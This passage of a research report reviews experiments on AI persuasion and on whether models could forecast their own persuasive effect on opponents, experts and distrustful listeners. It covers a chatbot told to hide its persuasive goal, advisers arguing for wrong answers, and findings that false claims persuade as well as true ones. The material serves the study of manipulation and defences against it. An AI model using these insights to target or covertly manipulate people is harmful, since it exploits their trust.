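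The newer models had improved more clearly at forecasting the size of effects. For GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5, the slope between forecasts and results was between 0.86 and 0.90. A slope of 1 would mean the forecasts needed no scaling, while GPT-4's forecasts for surveys needed to be roughly halved. But the studies also differed in how they produced the forecasts. Vivalt's models read full study plans and forecast each effect directly, so they could draw on the knowledge that most interventions achieve little. GPT-4 answered as one hypothetical person at a time, which may have made each message seem more influential than it was.

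Vivalt also asked the models for a range that should contain the result 80% of the time. For five of the six models, the range contained the result between 75% and 83% of the time, and the models tended to give wider ranges for effects they forecast less accurately. This would be useful in a model that persuades people, because a user who saw a forecast of 10 points with a range from −5 to 25 would know not to rely on the 10.

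This evidence doesn't show how well the newer models forecast persuasion. Vivalt's studies covered interventions such as pricing changes and school phone bans, and the effect of a subsidy may be easier to forecast than that of an argument. The searches found no 2026 study in which a newer model forecast AI's persuasive effects on people.

A model that forecasts the effects of its own messages could also introduce a bias that these studies can't detect, similar to the one that arose when GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra chose which conjectures to attempt. If a model drafts ten messages and sends the one with the highest forecast, that forecast will usually be too high, even if the ten forecasts are right on average. Researchers can correct for this by having the model forecast all ten messages and testing them all, or by fitting the correction only to messages that the model chose in earlier experiments.

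Researchers could test self-forecasts with little extra work by using existing experiments on AI persuasion. They could give the model that did the persuading a description of its experiment, without the results, and ask it to forecast its persuasive effect on each audience. The model could not have seen the results in training, because its training ended before the experiment began. The developer would only need to have kept that version of the model available.

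## Listeners who disagree and listeners who know the subject

Experiments on AI persuasion have measured some of the effects that messages written by models have on human listeners who disagree or who know the subject, but nobody asked the models to forecast those effects. The results therefore can't show whether a model can predict its effect on these listeners. They do show roughly what a correct prediction would have been, and which well-known ideas about these listeners would have led a model to predict wrongly.

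### Why opponents might resist

Psychologists explain in several ways why people reject arguments against their own views, and these explanations lead to different forecasts of persuasion. Ziva Kunda argued in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990) that people who want to reach a particular conclusion look for supporting facts and apply stricter standards to unwelcome evidence, but they still try to be reasonable and reach that conclusion only if they can make a respectable case for it. If she is right, a persuader should forecast small effects on opponents when the evidence is ambiguous and larger effects when it is too strong to explain away.

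In *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs* (2006), Charles Taber and Milton Lodge gave students arguments for and against gun control and affirmative action. The students rated arguments for their own side as stronger and spent longer on the other side's arguments, largely to think of objections. After reading both sides, students who had strong opinions or knew a lot about politics tended to become more extreme in their views. If listeners respond to an AI in the same way, the AI should forecast that it will persuade well-informed opponents least, and perhaps push them further away.

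Jack Brehm's *A Theory of Psychological Reactance* (1966) explains resistance to persuasion as a response to pressure. People who feel that someone is restricting their freedom to choose try to restore it, sometimes by doing the opposite of what they were told. A pushy message could therefore fail even with a listener who had no firm opinion, while a gentler version of the same argument might succeed with an opponent. A forecast that accounts for reactance should depend on how forcefully the model will argue.

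### Why knowledge might strengthen resistance

Knowledge could make people easier to persuade, because they understand the evidence better, or harder, because they can think of more objections. Dan Kahan and colleagues found an example of the second in *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government* (2017). They showed about 1,100 Americans a table of invented results for a skin cream. Of the 298 patients who used the cream, 223 got better, compared with 107 of the 128 who didn't. The largest number, 223, makes the cream look effective, but 75% of patients got better with it and 84% without it. People who were good with numbers were more likely to notice that patients did better without the cream.

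Other participants saw the same numbers in a table about whether banning concealed handguns reduced crime. For these participants, skill with numbers helped mainly when the right answer suited their politics. Highly numerate liberals and conservatives therefore disagreed about the table more than less numerate ones did. The highly numerate participants seem to have done the harder calculation mostly when they disliked the obvious answer.

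This experiment measured how people read a table, and nobody tried to persuade them. Someone who is good with numbers but disagrees with what the table shows might misread it on their own, yet accept the correct reading once a persuader explains it. The finding also concerns skill with numbers, which a person can have without knowing anything about gun policy.

### Evidence that opponents move too

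The most pessimistic forecast for opponents is that an argument will backfire and move them further from the persuader's side. Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler reported such a case in *When Corrections Fail* (2010), where conservatives who read that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction became more likely to believe that it had them. In *The Elusive Backfire Effect* (2019), Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter tested corrections on 52 issues with more than 10,000 people, and none of the corrections backfired.

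Alexander Coppock's *Persuasion in Parallel* (2023) describes survey experiments in which information moved supporters and opponents in the same direction and by about the same amount. If opponents start at 30 and supporters at 70, a message might move them to 35 and 75. They still disagree by 40 points, which could be mistaken for a sign that the message persuaded neither group.

Moving by the same number of points is not the only way to respond even-handedly to evidence. Suppose everyone treats an argument as doubling the odds that a claim is true:

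| Belief before | Belief after | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | +5 |
| 25% | 40% | +15 |
| 50% | 67% | +17 |
| 75% | 86% | +11 |
| 95% | 97% | +2 |

These listeners give the argument the same weight, but the one who starts at 50% moves more than three times as far as the one who starts at 5%. A firm opponent's small change in belief therefore does not prove motivated resistance.

In most experiments with AI persuaders, listeners who disagree shift toward the AI's position. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), GPT-4 Turbo talked with 2,190 people who believed a conspiracy theory. The conversations reduced belief by about 20%, equivalent to a drop from 80 to 64 on a 100-point scale. Influential theories had predicted that these beliefs would resist evidence because they meet psychological needs. ADL's *Short Dialogues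 with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories* extends the result to beliefs that may be tied to prejudice and to religious or ethnic identity.

The size of the effect varies widely. PsyPost's *Artificial intelligence reveals flaws in major theories of political persuasion* (2026) describes an experiment in which opposing arguments moved people by only about 2.5 to 4 points. Personalised messages and interactive chats did no better than one generic message. Motivational interviewing, a technique for helping people find their own reasons to change, was often the least effective. This counts against the simplest version of reactance, which predicts that a less forceful approach works better on opponents.

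Persuasion also depends on the topic. According to Tech Policy Press' *Can ChatGPT Change Your Mind*, 29% of participants in another study switched from an inaccurate belief to a more accurate one after talking to ChatGPT. Certainty fell for every inaccurate belief associated with Democrats and for most of those associated with Republicans, but not for beliefs about the causes of climate change and the safety of COVID-19 vaccines. A model that made a single forecast for all Republicans with inaccurate beliefs would have missed these exceptions.

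### AI against laypeople, debaters and canvassers

The experiments with elite debaters in *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provide the best evidence on which listeners respond differently to an AI and to a person. This is another title for the work discussed earlier. The four studies included 18,978 conversations with 6,923 listeners. In the first three, a persuader tried to win the listener over to one of ten UK policy stances. Conversations typically lasted 14 minutes, and nobody told the listeners whether they were talking to a person or an AI.

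Hackenburg and colleagues gave the human persuaders considerable advantages. The selected laypeople were roughly the top tenth of the 1,154 people in a persuasion tournament. The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the issues and spent about eight paid hours researching them. The canvassers came from a fundraising firm, and half had held at least about 10,000 canvassing conversations. The AI systems, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, had instructions to rely on facts and evidence.

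| Human persuaders | Number | Their persuasive effect | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Selected laypeople | 87 | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |

The last two columns add up to an effect of about 13 points for the AI in every row. A model could easily have underestimated its own effect on this task, because most published research on persuasion concerns human persuaders. A forecast based on what good human persuaders achieve would have been about 5 or 6 points too low.

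### Prior attitude and knowledge

The researchers then checked whether the AI's lead varied with 14 characteristics of listeners, covering demographics, politics and psychology. The AI was significantly more persuasive than the human persuaders in 45 of the 49 subgroups. After a correction for the number of tests, only two characteristics significantly changed the size of its lead:

| Characteristic | Lead at the 25th percentile | Lead at the 75th percentile |
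|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the stance beforehand | 8.7 points | 3.7 points |
| Knowledge of the issue beforehand | 7.0 points | 5.4 points |

The AI's lead was largest with listeners who started out less sympathetic, and somewhat larger with those who knew less.

It would be easy to read the first row as showing that the AI had its largest effect on unsympathetic listeners, but these figures compare the AI with people. The same leads could arise in quite different ways, as in these two invented cases:

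| | AI's effect | Humans' effect | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1, less sympathetic listeners | 20.0 | 11.3 | 8.7 |
| Case 1, more sympathetic listeners | 8.0 | 4.3 | 3.7 |
| Case 2, less sympathetic listeners | 12.0 | 3.3 | 8.7 |
| Case 2, more sympathetic listeners | 14.0 | 10.3 | 3.7 |

In the first case, the AI moves less sympathetic listeners much further than sympathetic ones. In the second, it moves less sympathetic listeners slightly less, but human persuaders do so badly with them that the AI's lead over humans is still larger with that audience. A model that predicted its effect from the published leads could therefore be wrong about which audience it would move more.

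The 2025 experiments measured the AI's own persuasive effect, which is the quantity a self-forecast must predict. Hackenburg and colleagues had 19 models discuss 707 political issues with 76,977 people in the UK. The average effect was 9.4 points across all participants and 15.2 points among those who initially disagreed. If half of the participants disagreed, the effect on the other half was about 3.6 points. The researchers also estimated that combining the most persuasive model, instructions and training they had tested would produce an effect of 15.9 points overall and 26.1 points among those who initially disagreed. These results rule out a general tendency for AI persuasion to backfire on people who disagree, at least among those willing to take part in such a study.

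The evidence about knowledge is weaker. In the 2026 experiments, the AI's lead was only 1.6 points smaller among better-informed listeners, and their knowledge may have made them harder or easier for both the AI and the human debaters to persuade. The lead may have been smaller because much of the AI's advantage comes from supplying information, some of which these listeners already had. The AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human speed and message length, it made about 12, and its lead over the best-performing debaters disappeared.

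In the 2025 experiments, telling a model about its listener raised its persuasive effect by an average of only 0.43 points. The simplest method gave the model the listener's initial rating and their explanation of it. The small gain suggests that much the same arguments work for different people, though the models may also have used the information poorly or learned enough about the listener from the conversation itself. Even if the same argument works best for everyone, it can move some people much further than others, so predicting a model's success may require information about the listener that does little to help the model persuade them.

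### Room to move on the scale

Opponents may show larger effects simply because they start further from the top of the scale. This could also explain why the AI's lead is smaller among listeners who already agree. Suppose an AI moves every listener 20% of the way from their starting point to 100, and a human persuader moves them 10%. A listener who starts at 25 rises 15 points with the AI and 7.5 with the human, so the AI leads by 7.5 points. A listener who starts at 65 rises 7 points with the AI and 3.5 with the human, so the lead is 3.5. These leads are close to the 8.7 and 3.7 that the researchers measured, even though both listeners in the example are equally receptive, meaning they move the same share of the way to 100.

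One check would be to compare only listeners who start far from the top of the scale. Those who start at 20 and those who start at 50 both have ample room to rise by 13 points, so the upper limit alone can't explain a large difference between them. A better check would be to have the model argue for the stance with half the listeners and against it with the other half. People who reject the stance have little room to move when the model argues against it. If room to move is the whole explanation, the people who disagree with the model should move furthest whichever side it takes, and by similar amounts on both sides.

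The cause of the larger effect among opponents matters when someone uses the forecast to decide whom to approach, because the extra points might disappear on a different scale or with a yes-or-no outcome such as a vote. If the task is only to forecast the effect in points, the model should predict a larger effect for opponents whatever the cause.

### Opponents who ended in support

Hackenburg and colleagues also report that 48% of listeners who initially opposed a stance ended up supporting it. This figure is a before-and-after change. If, for example, 10% of opponents in the control group also came to support the stance, the persuader would account for only 38 percentage points.

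The percentage of opponents who change sides also depends on how many started near the midpoint. If two opponents start at 45 and 10 and each rises by 13 points, the first becomes a supporter at 58 and the second remains an opponent at 23. A model could therefore forecast the average change exactly and still misjudge how many people will change sides.

A forecaster that gave every opponent a 48% chance of changing sides would be perfectly calibrated on this result without distinguishing those who would change from those who wouldn't. An opponent's starting rating is an obvious predictor, so a model should have to outperform a forecast based on that rating alone before anyone claims that it understands its opponents.

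Many of these new supporters may not have stayed persuaded. The researchers contacted listeners again 5 to 10 months later. Among those who replied, the AI's average effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9.

### Debaters who saw their own results

A persuader might learn to handle difficult listeners by seeing which conversations worked. The debaters had practised with real listeners before the first study, but nobody told them how persuasive they had been. Hackenburg and colleagues then invited them back, and 43 spent two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool. The tool showed how far each of their past conversations had shifted the listener's view and what the AI would have said at any point. They could also practise against the AI.

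After coaching, the debaters wrote messages that were 19% longer and made 54% more checkable claims per conversation. Their persuasive effect rose by only 1.0 point (95% confidence interval −0.5 to 2.5), so coaching might have helped a little, but the improvement was not statistically significant. The AI still led by 4.1 points.

The researchers didn't ask the debaters to forecast anything, so the coaching could have improved their forecasts without making the debaters more persuasive. But it may not have helped their forecasts much, because each debater had only about 18 past conversations to learn from. If changes in individual ratings have a standard deviation of 20 points, an average over 18 listeners has a margin of error of about ±9 points. With nine opponents and nine supporters, the margin for each group is about ±13 points, so a debater could easily misjudge which group was easier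 to persuade.

An AI could learn far more from such records because it can hold many more conversations. The AI systems held 6,489 in the first two studies, and the same calculation gives a margin of about half a point for that number. A model given those results, broken down by audience and compared with the control group, would have a much better basis for its forecasts than any individual debater.

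### The firmest believers in election fraud

Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026) report in *Dialogues on Democracy* that, among Republicans who believed fraud had affected the 2020 US presidential election, the firmest believers shifted their views the most when an AI challenged them. If this holds, it would be strong evidence against simple theories of resistance. In two experiments with 1,802 participants, each person described their own claim about fraud and rated how certain they were of it. GPT-4 Turbo then tried to change their mind.

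The conversations reduced people's belief that fraud had changed the result. In the first experiment, conversations tailored to a person's claim lowered this belief by 3.7 points more than conversations that merely told them they were wrong. In the second, tailored conversations lowered it by 3.6 points more than chats about whether cats or dogs make better companions.

The detailed results give only weak support to the idea that the firmest believers moved furthest. Hopkins and colleagues separated out the firmest believers, whom they call die-hards, and estimated the effect for them and for everyone else:

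| Reduction after the tailored argument | Die-hards | Others |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that fraud changed the result, first experiment | 4.2 | 3.3 |
| Belief that fraud changed the result, second experiment | 4.1 | 3.3 |
| Certainty in own claim, first experiment | 6.2 | 2.8 |
| Certainty in own claim, second experiment | 2.9 | 5.2 |

Die-hards moved further in three of the four comparisons, but the margin of error on each gap is about 5 points either way. The researchers also tested whether the effect changed steadily with initial belief. Only one of eight tests was significant, and it showed the opposite pattern, with the tailored argument achieving about 2.8 points less for every 20 points of extra initial belief. If the tests were independent and initial belief made no difference, the chance of at least one significant result would be about 34%, so this result deserves little weight too.

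Ordinary drift between two ratings could make the firmest believers seem more persuadable than they were. In the second experiment, two people in the control group whose beliefs initially differed by 20 points typically differed by only about 16 after the chat about pets. Without hearing any argument about elections, the firmer believer had dropped about 4 points relative to the other, which is as large as the whole effect of the tailored argument.

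The experiments may also have been too small to detect a real difference. If the argument lowered everyone's belief by 5% of its initial value, someone who started at 95 would fall by 4.75 points and someone who started at 65 by 3.25. Detecting that 1.5-point gap would require many more people. The results do show that the argument did not generally strengthen die-hards' belief.

*Accurate Information Can Substantially and Durably Increase Republicans' Beliefs in Election Integrity* (2026) reports much larger effects on a similar audience. Factual information raised Republicans' confidence in US elections by 0.6 to 0.8 standard deviations, and the effects persisted two weeks later. Hopkins and colleagues found an effect of about 0.12 standard deviations on belief about the 2020 result. They recruited only people who endorsed claims of fraud, and the treatments differed, which may explain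 part of the gap. But a model told only that it would be discussing election fraud with Republicans could have overestimated or underestimated its effect by a factor of five.

The larger study also reports effects of 0.7 to 0.86 standard deviations among highly engaged people. They moved about as far as everyone else, although Taber and Lodge's results would suggest they are the hardest group to move. Political engagement and knowledge of how elections work probably often go together, but they are different things.

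### Professional experts

None of these experiments recruited doctors, scientists or other professionals to hear arguments about their own field. The better-informed listeners knew more about a policy than other members of the public, which is very different from being an expert in it. The small difference in the AI's lead between better- and worse-informed listeners is therefore weak evidence about whether a model could persuade a cardiologist about a heart drug.

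Experts might resist an AI because they can spot its mistakes. Listeners in the 2026 experiments seemed largely unable to do so. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with listeners' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. Inaccurate claims were also about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones. A persuader that succeeds with the public by making many claims could therefore fail with an expert after its first false claim.

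Experts will also have heard more of the arguments before. In the 2025 experiments, each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points of persuasion. If an AI makes 37 claims and only the new ones count, a layperson who already knows 5 would move by 9.6 points, and an expert who already knows 30 would move by 2.1. This is a rough calculation for people unlike those in the experiments, and it could be too high or too low. An expert who meets a new and relevant result may recognise its importance and change their mind more than a layperson would.

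With so little direct evidence, a model asked to forecast its effect on experts should give a wide range. Researchers could narrow that range by having an AI forecast how much it will change doctors' and laypeople's views on the same medical claim, then having it discuss the claim with both groups, with a control group for each.

### What a forecaster could get wrong

The 2025 experiments show how much these ideas about opponents matter. Suppose a model knows its average effect will be 9.4 points and has to forecast its effect on people who initially disagree, which was 15.2 points. Suppose also that the average listener starts at 50 and the average opponent at 25.

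| Assumption about opponents | Forecast | Error |
|---|---|---|
| They backfire slightly | −3.0 | 18.2 too low |
| They move half as far as the average listener | 4.7 | 10.5 too low |
| They move as many points as everyone else | 9.4 | 5.8 too low |
| Everyone moves the same share of the way to 100 | 14.1 | 1.1 too low |

The starting ratings are invented, so the close match in the last row may be luck. But a model that had learned from its training text that opponents resist persuasion would have badly underestimated its effect on them. It would also have ranked the audiences in the wrong order, forecasting larger effects on supporters.

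The opposite mistake is to assume that more disagreement always means a larger effect. The 15.2 points are an average over everyone who disagreed, including people just below the midpoint. If listeners respond to arguments as in the table of odds, someone who starts at 5 will move much less than someone who starts at 25. A model that extended the pattern to the most hostile listeners would then be overconfident about the people for whom accurate predictions matter most. Experiments on volunteers could hide this mistake, because the most hostile people may refuse to talk to the persuader.

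Errors about how listeners' knowledge affects persuasion could be harder to notice. Suppose an argument moves less informed listeners by 7 points whichever side they start on, but moves well-informed opponents by 2 points and well-informed supporters by 12, as research on motivated reasoning might suggest. With equal numbers of supporters and opponents, the average effect is 7 points at both levels of knowledge. A model that forecast 7 points for everyone would look perfectly calibrated in a test that grouped listeners only by knowledge, but its forecasts would be 5 points too high for well-informed opponents and 5 points too low for well-informed supporters.

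## Listeners who distrust the persuader

A listener can reject an argument because they doubt the claim or because they distrust whoever is making it. Someone who supports rent control may still trust a chatbot that argues against it, and someone with no opinion on rent control may distrust anything a chatbot says. Several experiments have varied what people know about an AI persuader and measured how much it changed their minds. The models wrote their own messages and the listeners were human. No model forecast its own success, so the results show what a model would need to know to forecast well but not whether it can.

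Marian Friestad and Peter Wright argued in *The Persuasion Knowledge Model* (1994) that people learn from experience how others try to influence them, and use this knowledge once they recognise an attempt at persuasion. For example, a customer gives less weight to a shop assistant's compliment after realising that the assistant earns a commission. Their account implies that learning a writer's motive should affect readers much more than learning the writer's identity.

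### Labelling messages as AI-written

Some early research suggested that people hold AI authorship against a message. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, describes an experiment in which people judged the same arguments less persuasive when they were labeled as written by an AI than when they were labeled as written by a human. In another experiment, people who learned that an AI had written some advice thought its author was less competent but were just as willing to use the advice.

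Later experiments measured changes in opinion and found no penalty. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), messages about policies moved readers by 9.74 points on average. The effect did not differ significantly between messages labeled as written by AI, labeled as written by a human, or left unlabeled, even though 94.6% of readers who saw a label believed it.

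In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) tested labels in live conversations. They randomly assigned 1,500 UK adults to three groups, and each person talked with a GPT-5.6 chatbot that argued for a policy. One group saw no disclosure, another saw a prominent "AI-generated" label, and the third saw the label and the chatbot's actual instructions, including the stance it would argue for and an order to hide its persuasive goal.

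| What listeners saw | Average rise in support |
|---|---|
| No disclosure | 12.6 points |
| AI label | 13.1 points |
| AI label and the chatbot's instructions | 6.3 points |

These are before-and-after changes, since nobody had a neutral chat, but the groups can be compared fairly because people were randomly assigned to them. The label gave people almost no new information, because at least 98% of each group knew they had talked to an AI. Of those who saw no label, 30% later remembered seeing one.

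Seeing the chatbot's instructions halved the change in listeners' opinions. These listeners argued back more and were more aware afterwards that someone had tried to persuade them, as the persuasion knowledge model predicts. But they also learned that the chatbot was supposed to conceal its goal, so they may have reacted partly to the concealment.

### Warnings before a conversation

A much vaguer warning can work about as well. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) showed some participants a short text before they talked to a model. These participants read that language models can have motives beyond giving accurate information, that people can prompt them to persuade or manipulate, and that they may present only one side of an issue.

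In one experiment, 1,992 Americans discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1. In the other, 1,216 discussed one of 15 political questions with Grok 4.5. The model argued against each participant's initial view, or in a random direction if that view was near the middle of the scale. Across both experiments, the warning reduced the change in opinion by 48% (95% confidence interval 37% to 60%). It may have reduced persuasion by more than that, because some of the change without a warning was probably ordinary drift towards the middle, which a warning wouldn't prevent.

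Some participants in the Grok experiment also learned which side the model would take, but this made no detectable difference. Knowing that the model might be trying to persuade them seems to have been enough.

The pooled reduction was only about 2 points, because opinions on some issues changed little even without a warning. The percentage reduction was fairly consistent across topics, so a model that knew its listener had read the warning should halve its forecast rather than subtract a fixed number of points.

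A warning can also appeal to party loyalty. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) recruited 2,144 Americans who each held a view that most academic economists reject, for example about trade deficits or rent control. ChatGPT tried to change their minds. Before the conversation, some participants read that its training data favoured sources aligned with the opposing party, and saw a photograph of OpenAI's Sam Altman with a politician from that party. The warning reduced the change in opinion by 28%, and the share of people who completely reversed their view fell from 34% to 22%.

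The warned participants wrote and argued more, which fits motivated reasoning better than a quick decision to ignore a biased source.

Some warnings have no clear effect. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) asked people to choose an e-book from a catalogue in which a random fifth of the books were sponsored. When a chatbot only listed sponsored books first, 27% of people chose one. When it was also instructed to promote them, 61% did. Warning people about the promotion and marking the books as "Sponsored" lowered this to 55.5%, but the difference was not statistically significant.

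Even allowing for sampling error, the warning removed at most slightly more than a third of the 34-point increase. Shoppers may have already expected a shop to promote some of its stock, so the warning may have given them little new information about its intent. They also had less reason to resist, since a sponsored book can still be good.

### Playing a model in training

Teaching people how language models work is a broader approach than warning them about one conversation. In *Train Yourself as an LLM*, Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026) tested LLMimic, a 15-minute game in which players act as a model in training. They predict the next word, imitate sample answers and choose the response that earns a higher reward. The game also shows players how a model can learn to use emotional appeals and personalised messages.

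The researchers randomly assigned 274 US adults to play the game or watch a video about the history of AI. Each person then talked to a chatbot that asked for a charity donation, tried to get money out of them for no particular cause, or recommended a hotel. The payments were simulated.

LLMimic players were persuaded less often than people who watched the video, with an odds ratio of 0.58. At that ratio, if half of the people who watched the video were persuaded, about 37% of the players would be. The evidence is fairly weak because the 95% confidence interval, 0.34 to 0.99, almost includes 1, which would mean no effect.

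The game doesn't seem to have worked by making people trust AI less. Trust fell by a similar amount in both groups, and people's initial trust didn't predict whether they were persuaded. Players scored higher on a self-rated test of AI literacy, but those scores didn't predict resistance either. A listener's answers to these questionnaires would therefore have given a model little basis for adjusting its forecast, though knowing that the listener had played the game might have helped.

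### Advisers with a record of errors

People can also distrust a persuader because it has been wrong before. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, studied this in four experiments. Participants answered 30 difficult questions with two possible answers, mostly about physics, probability and logic, and rated their confidence in each answer. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser instructed to argue for a particular answer.

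In the third experiment, the adviser was GPT-4.5, and it argued for the correct answer in either all or none of the first four conversations. In the fifth, it argued for the wrong answer to a question that the participant had confidently answered correctly. The researchers also randomly decided whether participants would learn the correct answer after each conversation. The table shows how many participants switched to the adviser's wrong answer in the fifth conversation.

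| Adviser's first four answers | Participants told the correct answers | Participants not told |
|---|---|---|
| All correct | 67% | 38% |
| All wrong | 21% | 48% |

A bad record greatly reduced the adviser's influence when there was feedback, but had no detectable effect without it. The unhelpful adviser even did 10 points better than the helpful one, though with about 50 people in each group, the margin of error is about 20 points either way.

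The same pattern appeared in the first two experiments on questions participants were unsure about. Among those who received feedback, a helpful adviser persuaded 95% and an unhelpful one persuaded 61%. Without feedback, the figures were 90% and 89%.

Even after learning that the adviser had been wrong four times in a row, most people followed its advice when they were unsure of their own answer, though they rated its reliability at only 2.5 out of 7. Participants who received no feedback also noticed some of the errors, since they estimated that the helpful adviser had been wrong less often, but they followed both advisers equally. Jones and colleagues relate this to the distinction between trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour. Asking listeners how much they trust a model measures the attitude, but forecasting persuasion requires predicting whether they will follow its advice.

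The persuasion knowledge model doesn't fully explain these results, because participants thought the unhelpful adviser was about as likely to be making honest mistakes as deceiving them on purpose. They may have just learned that its answers were usually wrong. In line with this, a bad record also reduced the influence of an adviser that stated its answer without argument, from 25% to 6%.

Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in language models starts high and is "lost rather than gained". In their fourth experiment, GPT-5 persuaded 83% of the people who disagreed with it in the first conversation, before it had a record of being right or wrong. In the fifth, it persuaded 90% of those who had seen it be right every time and 55% of those who had seen it be right half the time. But GPT-5 argued for the truth more often in the first conversations than in the last, which makes the starting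 figure too high. In a better-matched comparison, the starting figure is 74%, so a perfect record added 16 points and a mixed record subtracted 19. This suggests that a forecaster should adjust for good records as well as bad ones.

### Confidence and the habit of thinking things through

Participants who were more confident in their own answers were harder to persuade in all four experiments. Confidence mattered mainly when their first answer was correct. As confidence rose from 50% to 90%, the estimated chance of being talked out of a correct answer fell from 82% to 60%, while the chance of being talked out of a wrong answer and into the right one fell only from 83% to 77%.

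Need for cognition, a liking for effortful thinking, also predicted resistance. People who scored one standard deviation higher were about 4 percentage points less likely to be persuaded. Self-rated expertise didn't predict resistance, although people who claimed more expertise did answer more questions correctly. This might not hold for professional experts, since only 3% of the self-ratings were "advanced".

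A persuader could use these findings by asking listeners how sure they are before predicting its success. It would still have to work out whether a confident listener was right. A model told to argue for a false claim might be able to identify the claim as false, and should then lower its prediction for confident opponents more than it would when arguing for a true claim.

### What stated trust predicts

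Most recent evidence suggests that distrust of AI in general does not make people harder to persuade, so measuring it with a short questionnaire would probably not improve forecasts much. In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), 1,523 Americans discussed policy proposals with various models. Models instructed to argue for one side shifted people's positions about 10.6 percentage points more than models that discussed the topic naturally. The effect did not vary significantly with people's trust in language models, their familiarity with them or how neutral they thought the models were.

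Part of that result is not very informative, because when models discussed the topic naturally, they had no detectable effect that trust could strengthen or weaken. The conversations in which models argued for a side are a better test. In those, people who saw language models as more neutral seemed to change their views somewhat more, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

DiGiuseppe and Robison, by contrast, changed how neutral people thought ChatGPT was, which reduced persuasion. The two results are compatible, because someone who generally thinks AI is biased may not think about it during a conversation about taxes, whereas someone who has just read that ChatGPT favours the other party probably will. General trust in AI didn't alter the effect of their warning either.

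*The persuasive power of large language models* (Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst, 2026) found that people can distrust a source and still be persuaded by it. The researchers told 403 Americans that a chatbot came from either an American or a Chinese company, though everyone talked to GPT-4o. Before the conversation, participants trusted the good intentions and integrity of the supposedly Chinese model less, but thought it equally competent. The chatbot then argued against their view on government surveillance or social media. Opinions moved by about 10 points on average, with no significant difference between the two labels.

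The experiment was large enough to rule out a difference of more than about 5 points, or half of the average change. A Bayesian comparison also favoured no difference by 12 to 1. But DiGiuseppe and Robison found a reduction of 28%, which would be only about 3 points here, too small for Liu and colleagues' equivalence test to exclude. Liu and colleagues also told participants only where the model came from, not that anyone wanted to use it to influence them.

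People may overlook doubts about the source because they respond mainly to the arguments. *Just the Facts* (2026) examined conversations in which AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories, and linked larger reductions to factual argument rather than rapport or empathy. If listeners are judging the facts, their opinion of the chatbot matters less, unless they suspect it has selected the facts to mislead them.

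Orchinik and Rand cite two earlier studies in which people who distrusted AI were persuaded less. Stated distrust may therefore help a little in predicting persuasion in some settings, but it can also fail to reflect large changes in persuasion. In their own experiments, the warning halved the change in opinion but lowered general trust in AI by less than 1 point out of 100, a difference that could be due to chance.

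### What the persuader can't see

A model could forecast badly because it lacks information about what its listeners have read or experienced. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, the chatbot had no information about which disclosure its listener had seen. If it had correctly forecast a change of about 13 points for listeners who saw no disclosure or only the label, it would have made the same forecast for listeners who saw the chatbot's instructions, and that forecast would have been about 7 points too high.

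The advice experiments show that knowing its own record would only partly solve the problem. Suppose the four groups in the table of advisers are equally common:

| What the model knows | Forecasts | Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Only the overall success rate | 43.5% for everyone | 0.246 |
| Its own record | 52.5% if right, 34.5% if wrong | 0.238 |
| Its own record and whether the listener received feedback | 67%, 38%, 21% or 48% | 0.218 |

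Knowing its record gives the model less than a third of the possible improvement. The rest depends on whether the listener found out that the earlier answers were right or wrong, which may have happened after the conversation ended. Outside an experiment, a model may not remember its earlier conversations with the listener.

Simulated listeners may not show this kind of resistance. Fan and colleagues took their scenario, a request for money for no particular cause, from an OpenAI test in which one model tries to get another to pay. GPT-4o succeeded up to 57% of the time in that test, but with only 32.4% of the people who had watched the video. A forecast based on the test could have been about 25 percentage points too high. They suggest that people consider the intent and credibility behind a request, although the test and the study may also have differed in other ways.

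Researchers could supply the missing information by describing Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's three groups to the same GPT-5.6 model and asking it to forecast how much it would persuade each one. A good forecaster would predict nearly equal persuasion for the group given no disclosure and the group shown the AI label, and about half as much for the group that saw the instructions. A model that had learned from the early research on labels might wrongly lower its forecast for the label group too.

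Without such information, the model would have to look for signs of distrust during the conversation. Warned listeners tend to argue back more, but Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found that people who initially opposed the policy did too. A model could easily confuse the two groups and so mispredict its success. In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, opponents changed their views more than the average listener, while listeners who knew the chatbot's intent changed theirs only half as much as those who didn't.

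## Attitudes, actions and everyday use

In most experiments on AI persuasion, researchers pay people to discuss a topic with a model and ask their opinion immediately afterwards. A model could forecast the result correctly and still be far wrong about its influence in everyday use, or about whether people would act on their new opinions. The experiments below tested models' own messages on people in other settings and with other outcomes. No model forecast its own effect, so the results show only how much the correct forecast changes with the outcome.

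### Eight weeks of covert argument

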